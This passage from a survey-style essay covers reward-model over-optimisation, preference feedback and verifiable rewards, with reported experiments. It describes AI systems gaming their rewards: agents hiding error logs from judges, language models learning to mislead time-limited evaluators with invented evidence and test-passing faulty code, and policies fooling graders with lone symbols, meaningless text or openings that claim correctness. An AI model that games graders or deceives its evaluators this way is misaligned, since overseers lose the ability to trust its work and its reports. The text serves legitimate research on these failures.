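The gold model's scores are correct by definition in these experiments. The experiments therefore measure how badly a proxy copies the gold model, but they don't test whether a judge's labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from people's feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that copied those people's judgments more accurately would still have rewarded this behaviour.

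A gold model also makes no errors from fatigue, and by default its labels are consistent. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this by sampling some of their labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6 per cent of them, and the gains followed roughly the same curve. But these errors are independent and fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, whereas a person who consistently favours confident or flattering answers introduces a bias that the reward model can learn.

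The gold model and its proxies may also share mistakes. In the 2022 experiments, all came from the GPT-3 family. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold reward keeps rising after people's ratings would have started to fall, so the measured peak comes too late. The newer experiments reduce this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family. But a gold model is also a learned reward model, and nobody checked against human judgements whether it stays reliable on heavily optimised answers.

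The Atari experiments don't have this weakness, because the game computes the score exactly however strangely the agent plays. The true reward did collapse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. But those experiments have no fitted law, and no one has shown that the curve for language models applies to games, where the agent usually starts from random play.

### Repairing the reward during training

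The fitted law gives a rough idea of how much online feedback could help. Suppose researchers divide training into k rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh labels before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up. Each round then covers a distance of d/k, and the total becomes

R(d) = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The new term, βd ln k, is the gain from using k rounds instead of one. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, one round of training to the peak at d = 10.3 gives a true reward of 3.1. Four rounds over the same total distance give 7.4, because each round stays on the steep early part of its curve.

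Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, since the reward would grow without limit, and they expect it to fail when rounds become too short. Fresh labels also don't remove the part of the shortfall caused by random errors, which the formula includes in α.

Comparisons can also repair a reward that somebody wrote by hand. A handwritten reward can have loopholes of its own: a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of cars may block the on-ramps to a motorway. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to such a reward. Cao and colleagues did the same for robot arms, but the new method looks specifically for exploits:

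1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. A judge compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be a simple set of rules or an older controller.
3. A neural network learns a correction from all the comparisons so far.
4. The agent trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

Comparing clips of the agent with clips of a reference policy lets the judge weigh an exploit against more ordinary behaviour, which isn't possible when both clips show the same exploit.

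The loss also leads the network to correct wrong rankings mostly by lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour. Where the handwritten reward already ranks a pair as the judge does, the loss penalises any change. Where the ranking is wrong, it penalises only changes to the preferred behaviour's reward. Suppose the handwritten reward gives an exploit 10 and an ordinary run 6, but the judge prefers the ordinary run. Raising that run to 11 would correct the ranking of this pair, but the exploit would still outrank every other ordinary run. Lowering the exploit to 5 removes the incentive to use it. The penalties shrink over successive rounds, so the network can still raise rewards that the handwritten formula had set too low.

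Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method consistently beat both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the handwritten one. It also needed substantially fewer preferences to produce good policies. The preference labels were simulated with a Bradley-Terry model, so they reflected the true reward of an exploit, up to random error, whereas a human labeller would first have to recognise the exploit.

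## Whether an agent can surpass the people who judge it

Judges can't mark down an exploit they don't recognise or reward a good strategy that looks bad to them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton conclude that an agent trained on human judgments will usually meet "an impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. They want agents to learn from measured results instead.

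### The argument for a ceiling

Their argument has three premises:

1. People judge an action before they know its consequences.
2. People undervalue some strategies that are better than the ones they would choose themselves.
3. An agent trained on people's judgments learns only what they value, so it can't discover the strategies they undervalue.

Silver and Sutton call such judgments "human prejudgement". An expert who picks the better of two cake recipes is prejudging them. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a *grounded reward*, a signal that measures what the action led to. Silver and Sutton therefore object to people judging an action before seeing its result, but still accept people as a source of reward.

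Later in the essay, Silver and Sutton drop the word "usually" and write that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", a stronger claim that a single counterexample would refute.

How well the argument applies depends on what the judges look at. The Atari judges saw clips that showed an outcome, such as the ball breaking a brick, but not how the game ended. A chess teacher who marks a single move judges how good it looks. A reader with three minutes to assess an answer about a long story may not be able to check it.

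### Recognising better play

Judges don't have to recognise a good strategy if they can see its outcome. In Breakout, digging a tunnel at the edge of the wall looks no better than hitting bricks anywhere else. But once the ball gets behind the wall, it breaks many bricks quickly, and a judge who has never thought of tunnelling will still prefer that clip. The reward model learns to give higher rewards for breaking bricks, and the agent can then learn to dig because digging leads to more broken bricks. Similarly, the people who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip had to recognise a flip but didn't have to know which torques would produce one.

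Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested how far an agent can get beyond the play that its judges have seen. Their method, T-REX, works as follows:

1. A judge or a program ranks 12 recorded games from worst to best.
2. A program cuts about 6,000 pairs of clips from the recordings and labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as the winner.
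3. A reward model learns from these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. A new agent trains on the frozen reward model for 50 million frames, with no further labels.

Training an agent only to imitate recorded games doesn't teach it to play better than the games it copies. A ranking of the recordings provides information about what makes one game better than another. For example, if players break more bricks in the higher-ranked Breakout games, a reward for breaking bricks explains the ranking, and an agent trained on that reward can keep collecting it long after the point where the best recorded game ended.

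| Game | Best recorded game | Agent trained on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The agents beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, but the recordings were easy to beat because they came from score-trained agents early in training. The recordings were also ranked by true score, and the table shows the best of three training runs. In Qbert, the agent found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no recording showed. The learned reward matched the score poorly in that game, so this result may be due more to luck than to the ranking. In Pong, the agent tended toward long games without a clear winner, much like the 2017 agents that received all their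 labels at the start.

Brown and colleagues then replaced the score with human judgments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched pairs of recorded games and picked the better performance. Each pair received six answers, and the most common one became the label. These labels agreed with the score for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. The agents still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

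This is a narrow counterexample to the stronger version of Silver and Sutton's claim. The agents played better than anything the workers had seen, but nobody measured how well the workers could play. Careful human judgment may not have been necessary. On the robot tasks, ranking the recordings by when they occurred in training usually worked about as well as ranking them by score. A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), generates its rankings by adding noise, without human preference labels.

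### Random errors and shared errors

The workers' majority answer was right only 63 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, each worker was right only about 55 per cent of the time. The agents could still learn because a reward model fits many comparisons at once, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Suppose a judge is right 70 per cent of the time and makes independent errors. The chance that at least 6 of 11 judgments are right is

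Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judgments are right. The sum is 0.92. The table compares this judge with one who has a blind spot and one who is usually wrong. The judge with the blind spot is right 90 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the rest, which also averages 70 per cent.

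| Judgments per question | Right 70% of the time on every question | Blind spot on a quarter of questions | Right 40% of the time on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% | 2% |

Repeating each question makes the judge who is usually wrong less accurate, and it can't raise the accuracy of the judge with the blind spot above 75 per cent. A test that asks each question only once would not distinguish the judge with the blind spot from the one whose errors are random, since both would score 70 per cent.

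If judges' errors are random, an agent that combines many of their judgments can also play better than any of them. In a game with 50 decisions, each worth a point, a judge who chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time scores 35 on average and gets a perfect score about once in 56 million games. An agent that follows the majority of 11 such judgments at every decision averages 46, and with 101 judgments it almost always scores 50.

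*Transcendence* (2024) reports a similar finding for a chess model that learned by imitation instead of from preferences. The model was trained on the games of players up to a set skill level and surpassed the best of them, but only when it strongly favoured the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, which works like a majority vote. The paper also proves that a model can outperform even a single expert whose mistakes are uniformly random. Neither effect corrects a mistake that all the players share.

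It therefore matters whether judges' errors are random, but researchers seldom provide evidence that they are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on human feedback in which most methods sections didn't report how often judges agreed. Even those figures wouldn't show whether the errors were random, because judges who make the same mistakes also agree with each other.

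### Judging before the consequences

In chess, a player might give up the queen and win 12 moves later. A judge who sees only the sacrifice will probably prefer an ordinary move, but one who watches the games that follow from each move to the end will prefer the sacrifice, even without understanding why it worked. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaZero, a program that learned from the results of games against itself and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. A person could supply the same reward by reporting who won.

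The drawback, as with any feedback given once per episode, is that the result doesn't identify the moves that decided it.

Research ideas provide direct evidence of how much judgments change once the results are in. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experts rated ideas from language models and from people, first as proposals and then after researchers had carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the ratings for effectiveness:

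| Source of the idea | Rated as a proposal | Rated after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Person | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The language models' lead disappeared, and the final difference in favour of people isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished projects looked at the results and found weaknesses that the first reviews had missed. Researchers had changed some of the ideas during the projects, but this explained only a small part of the drop.

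These ratings support the premise that people misjudge actions before seeing their consequences. But the first reviewers overvalued the language models' ideas, so the ratings don't show that people undervalue what they don't understand. The averages don't rule out that reviewers also undervalued a few exceptional ideas. An agent trained on the first reviewers' ratings might learn to write proposals that sound effective, which would limit its performance for a different reason from the one Silver and Sutton give.

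People can judge the simulated consequences of an action without waiting for the real ones. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with language models that acted as consultants. Evaluators judged the advice after seeing a simulated outcome. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, the resulting models were significantly more useful than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. Preference training therefore doesn't have to rely on evaluators predicting the consequences themselves, though this method depends on an accurate simulation. *RLHS* acknowledges that simple simulations may be inadequate for long processes with many stages.

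### Work that judges can't check

Showing people the finished work doesn't help if they can't tell whether it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model for human approval on such tasks affects people's judgment.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

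Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, and how often they were wrong overall, before and after the model was trained on these rewards.

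| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent about as long on the questions as before and slightly longer on the programs.

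In the first row, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing. If 11 evaluators each independently had a 58.5 per cent chance of being wrong on each question, their majority would be right only 28 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real questions differ in difficulty, but it shows why hiring more evaluators may not help once a model has learned to exploit their weaknesses.

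Researchers dispute whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to give the same letter in about 98 per cent of its answers.

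They then supplied the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. They also note that training software commonly shortens inputs.

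The human results still show that people can become much worse at judging a model after it trains on a flawed reward, but they don't show how often this happens when the reward model and the agent have the information they need. The rerun doesn't isolate the judge's effect either, because Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both models at once. A fairer test of whether an agent can surpass its judge would give the full story to the agent and withhold it only from the judge.

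### Judges who see only part of the behaviour

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically analyse the case where the agent knows the true state of its environment, while the judge sees only part of it and guesses the rest. In their model, the judge chooses between clips according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the return each clip appears to have instead of its true return.

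In one example, an agent installs software and a judge reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean the installation failed or the agent never tried. Suppose, using invented values, that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. If the judge thinks 20 per cent of empty logs conceal a failure, the judge values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

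| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The agent learns to hide errors even though the judge reads the log correctly. More comparisons would only make the reward model reproduce the 2.5 more exactly. The agent would show its errors if the judge suspected that more than 80 per cent of empty logs hid a failure.

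Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better because the judge overestimates it more. They call a second fault *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value so that the judge underestimates it less. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves an empty log and the judge is suspicious, the agent may produce a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read. Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where each state always looks the same to the judge. In these cases, a policy that looks best but isn't truly best must show at least one of the two faults relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

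A better model of the judge can help an agent learn the right behaviour. In four small simulated cases, the standard method always learned the wrong behaviour. A method given exactly what the judge saw and believed learned the right behaviour in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

Even that knowledge may not be enough, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. So the judge's comparisons, however many there are, can't show whether the two kinds of success should have different rewards. Unlike uncertainty from random mistakes, this uncertainty remains until the judge sees more than the log.

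### Choosing which outcomes count

Silver and Sutton's remedy is to have people choose which measured outcomes matter, instead of judging the agent's actions. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust the reward according to how satisfied the user said they were. The agent could then learn mostly from measurements, with a little human feedback to direct it.

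A user could benefit from an exercise plan without understanding how it works, but would have to notice when the measurements no longer reflected the goal. For example, an agent rewarded for steps could suggest attaching the step counter to a dog. Someone who looked only at the readings would be in the same position as the judge who reads only the log. Silver and Sutton expect users to correct such rewards over time, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Under their proposal, users therefore need to recognise a good result rather than a good strategy, which is often but not always easier.

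### When the judge's competence is a ceiling

Judges' mistakes about a strategy keep an agent from learning it when three conditions hold together:

- The judges make the same mistake repeatedly, so additional answers don't cancel it.
- The strategy's benefits don't appear in anything the judges see and value during training.
- The reward model can't infer the strategy's value from the judgments that are correct.

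If one of these conditions fails, the agent may surpass its judges, but this isn't guaranteed. The limit on its performance depends on what the judges can recognise in the material they see, not on how well they could do the task themselves. For example, someone who judges individual chess moves poorly may still judge finished games reliably.

All three conditions probably held in Montezuma's Revenge, where the judges' dislike of deaths made the agent passive. The judges could have recognised real progress, but the passive agent produced no clips of it, and their other answers did little to train the reward model to give risk-taking a high score.

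## Preference rewards and checkable answers in language models

In mathematics and programming, a program can score a language model's output, much as an Atari game scores its player. This program, called a checker, compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. The result can serve both as a grade and as a reward for training, called a *verifiable reward*. Researchers can therefore train one copy of a model on a reward model and another on the checker, then grade both with the checker. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured results of this kind.

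The analogy with Atari fails in several ways. An Atari agent starts with random play, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text and can solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins. The model also receives a single reward for an answer that is often thousands of tokens long, whereas a game awards points along the way. An Atari score is exact by definition, but a checker can reject a correct answer because of how it is written.

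### How training with a verifiable reward works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first studying worked solutions. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, or 512 in total.
2. A program grades every answer. In mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a box so that the program can find it. In programming, the code has to pass a set of tests. The model also earns a reward, with equal weight, for marking off its reasoning from its answer.
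3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. A KL penalty and a limit on each change keep the policy from moving too fast.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

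DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers, with no one judging its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors.

Training on a preference reward model instead of a checker changes only how answers are graded. The reward model doesn't need a known answer, so it can grade a poem as easily as a sum, although comparisons must first be collected to train it. Its scores also distinguish between answers that a checker would treat as equal, so the language model can still learn from a question when all its answers are wrong. The *ACECODER* (2025) checker, for example, gives a program 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any, so a program that fails one test scores no higher than one that fails them all.

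### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models to score either final answers or individual steps in reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such models had proved susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process. Retraining matters because refitting the reward model as the agent changed was what kept the Atari agents from exploiting it for long.

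DeepSeek used reward models to train DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on general questions. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preference labels came from a machine, as many do in recent work. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, and the team discarded pairs with similar scores. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

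The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Stopping early also follows from the over-optimisation laws.

### The same model and problems with a different reward

Two studies compared rewards directly by training the same model on the same problems with different rewards. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers and a 7-billion-parameter reward model specialised in mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) made ten passes over 10,000 problems with a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters. Both kept the reward model frozen, so they resemble the frozen-model tests on Atari more than the main Atari results.

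The table gives average accuracy in per cent on tests with checkable answers. The tests differ between the two studies, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Study and model | Before reinforcement learning | Checker | Frozen reward model | Checker and reward model combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Tao and colleagues, OctoThinker-8B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
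| Hong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.9 | 57.5 | 38.9 | 58.0 |
| Hong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

In the first study, the gap was small. The reward model produced 81 per cent of the checker's improvement on Qwen3-4B and slightly more than the checker's on OctoThinker-8B. In the second study, training on the reward model left both models far worse than they started. The damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B may be even greater than reported, because Hong and colleagues give its average as 38.9, but its five test scores in their table average 29.2.

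The reward-model run's accuracy collapsed late in training. On MATH500, one of the five tests, it reached 58 per cent, then fell below 52 per cent around step 120 as the predicted reward jumped to nearly 1. Final accuracy was 29.7 per cent. The checker-trained model finished at 57.6 per cent, so stopping the reward-model run at its peak would have given about the same accuracy on this test. But the predicted reward did not reveal the drop, and the researchers could identify the peak only because they had a checker to measure accuracy.

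Hong and colleagues' reward model, which was given the correct answer to each problem, judged 89 per cent of answers correctly on a separate test, compared with 80 per cent for a rule-based checker. Nonetheless, training with the checker produced the better model, probably because of distribution shift.

Several differences between the studies could explain why only one saw a collapse. Tao and colleagues used a larger reward model, which should delay over-optimisation according to Gao and colleagues' results, and they had fewer problems to train on. The two reward models also learned from different data. Neither study varied these factors one at a time with the reward model alone.

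These experiments also don't measure how much performance is lost by learning from people. Hong and colleagues trained their reward model on labels on which a rule-based checker and a language model agreed, and reward models for mathematics generally learn from problems with checkable answers, so these runs are closer to the Atari runs with synthetic labels. Ordinary preference models could be much worse at this task. Hong and colleagues tested five without showing them the correct answer, and they judged only 47 to 53 per cent of mathematical answers correctly.

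Some of Qwen's gain in the table may have little to do with the reward. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids Qwen models because earlier work found that they improve on a standard mathematics test even when the rewards are random or wrong. This can't explain the collapse, however, because the Llama model collapsed too.

### Rewards for individual steps

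A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which could make up for having only one reward per answer but also gives the policy more scores to exploit. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a policy trained on a frozen process reward model stopped putting its answers in boxes, and its accuracy fell to 4.3 per cent. Adding the checker's reward to the step rewards didn't prevent the collapse. Part of the drop may be due to the grader finding no answer to check, but a model that never gives its answer in the required form has still failed the task.

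Rewarding steps can work. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared five kinds of reward for a model with 494 million parameters. Rewarding only the steps gave the best result, 63.7 per cent on a set of grade-school problems, and a mixture of 90 per cent outcome reward and 10 per cent step reward gave the worst. The study tested one small model on easy problems, but it shows that the effect of step rewards depends on the details of the reward.

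### When a checker rejects correct answers

A rule-based checker may treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as different answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on four sets of mathematics problems. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14 per cent of correct answers. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

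*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a far more extreme figure. On 168 answers that are hard to check, a rule-based checker agreed with the true labels only 5.95 per cent of the time, while the language model o3 agreed 94.05 per cent of the time. These figures add up to exactly 100, as they would if the set contained only answers on which the checker and o3 disagreed. They show how badly a checker can do on its hardest cases, but are weak evidence of how it does on typical ones.

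A checker that rejects most correct answers gives the model little to learn from. When Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 hard-to-check problems, the model trained with a checker scored 47.4 per cent on the easy-to-check tests, slightly less than before training, while the model trained with a reward model scored 55.1 per cent. The advantage of a checker therefore depends on training with problems whose correct answers it will usually accept.

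Reward models make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. With a low acceptance threshold, Tao and colleagues' reward model accepted 92 per cent of the correct answers in a set of 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, but also 46 per cent of the wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68 per cent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

Their combined method, HERO, uses the checker to separate the answers and the reward model to rank them within each group:

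reward of a rejected answer = −α + 2αs

reward of an accepted answer = (1 − β) + 2βs

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled from 0 to 1 within the group. If α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't get a higher reward than an accepted one, but the reward model can still distinguish between answers when the checker rejects them all. Ranking the rejected answers contributed more to the results than ranking the accepted ones.

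The small range offers only limited protection, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the checker rejects all 16 answers to a question, differences of a few hundredths in the reward model's scores become full-sized advantages, and the model is in effect training on the reward model alone for that question.

Hong and colleagues combined the two in another way. At each step, they updated the reward model with an answer the checker had accepted and a copy that a language model had altered to make it wrong. This prevented the collapse, much as online feedback did on Atari, but the final accuracy was only about half a point higher than with the checker alone.

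### Graders that accept nonsense

Huang and colleagues tried to recover answers that the rule-based checker had rejected by passing them to a second checker, a small language model that compared each one with the known answer. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, whose average accuracy was 41.0 per cent. Training with the rule-based checker alone raised it to 55.0 per cent, and adding the second checker raised it to 57.3 per cent.

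Fine-tuning the second grader helped it recognise more correct answers in tests. After about 450 steps of training, however, the policy began producing outputs that the grader wrongly rewarded, mostly single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. The reward rose sharply while the true accuracy, as judged by the stronger model GPT-4o, fell steeply. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6 per cent, barely better than with the checker alone.

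To see how common this weakness is, they paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of fake answer. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted these answers. A misleading opening is a sentence that claims the answer is correct.

| Grader | Empty symbols | Meaningless text | Misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grader before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same grader after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
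| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Size doesn't reliably protect a grader from fake answers, since a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters accepted nearly a fifth of the empty symbols. The most robust grader in the table, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing reasoning first, so a fake answer has less to influence. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the grader's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout.

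The policy did not learn to exploit the small grader that had not been fine-tuned, even though that grader accepted almost a quarter of the empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. A grader that works with one policy may therefore fail with a stronger one.

All these graders could see the correct answer, which makes their job much easier than judging an essay.

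### Qualities without a checker

Most of what people value in writing, advice or judgment can't be checked against a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be verified. DeepSeek has separated the two kinds of task since before R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used rules to grade answers that a program can check and a reward model to grade creative writing.

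A rubric, or list of written criteria, lies between the two. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for advice on a headache gives a weight of 3 to naming the warning signs, 2 to asking about medication and 1 to using plain language. An answer that does the first and last earns 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a checker is the special case with one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

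Rubrics are useful even where a checker exists. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model whose developers added a rubric to the usual tests. Tests show whether the final code works, but not whether the model reproduced the fault before fixing it or tested its repair properly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study in which combining checkers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

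Written rules may also delay over-optimisation. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from preference data and rewards a model for following them. Its win rates against other models' answers stayed high over two passes through the data, while those of two of the three comparison methods fell after step 52. The third also held up, so written rules aren't the only way to avoid the decline. Each measurement used 128 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a win rate near 50%, so small changes may be noise.

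A model can still satisfy a rubric without giving a good answer. In the headache example, it could list every warning sign to everyone who asks, which would earn the points but frighten most readers. The language model that applies the rubric can also be wrong. KAT-Coder's developers found that an untrained model didn't follow their rubric strictly, so they trained a specialised judge to find violations without reporting false ones. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader shows that training a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to fool.

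### A score can be the wrong target

The *DeepSeek-V3* report describes rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation. This is reasonable when the answer is a single number in a box, which a model can hardly get right except by solving the problem or guessing. But a correct number doesn't show that the solution is readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained only on checkable rewards, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that performance dropped slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, but the team kept the reward because people preferred the result.

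*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares a checker that makes random mistakes with one that measures the wrong thing. A small model solved 18.3 per cent of a set of grade-school problems with three worked examples, and 44.4 per cent after 80 training steps with an exact checker. When the checker misjudged a random 10 per cent of answers, two runs kept 91 and 106 per cent of that gain. The model couldn't exploit these mistakes because they didn't depend on what it wrote, and a correct answer still earned an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a wrong one.

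With a reward for format alone, the model used the required format 97 per cent of the time and so received nearly the maximum reward, but its accuracy improved only about a third as much as with the exact checker.

The damage is greater when a checker consistently accepts a particular kind of wrong answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against a flawed checker raised the share of a model's answers that passed from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs showed the same pattern. This was a severe test, since more than half the answers the checker accepted were already wrong at the start. But after only 320 sampled answers per run, the model was being rewarded almost entirely for exploiting the checker's known weakness.

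## What more and better feedback can buy

When no program can check an agent's work, developers have to pay for judgments. They can buy more labels, more careful labels, or tools that help the judge. Which of these is worth the money depends on what limits the agent's performance.

### What a label costs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours of labour, costing $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. The computing for one run cost about $25, so even free labels would have cut the total only from $61 to $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

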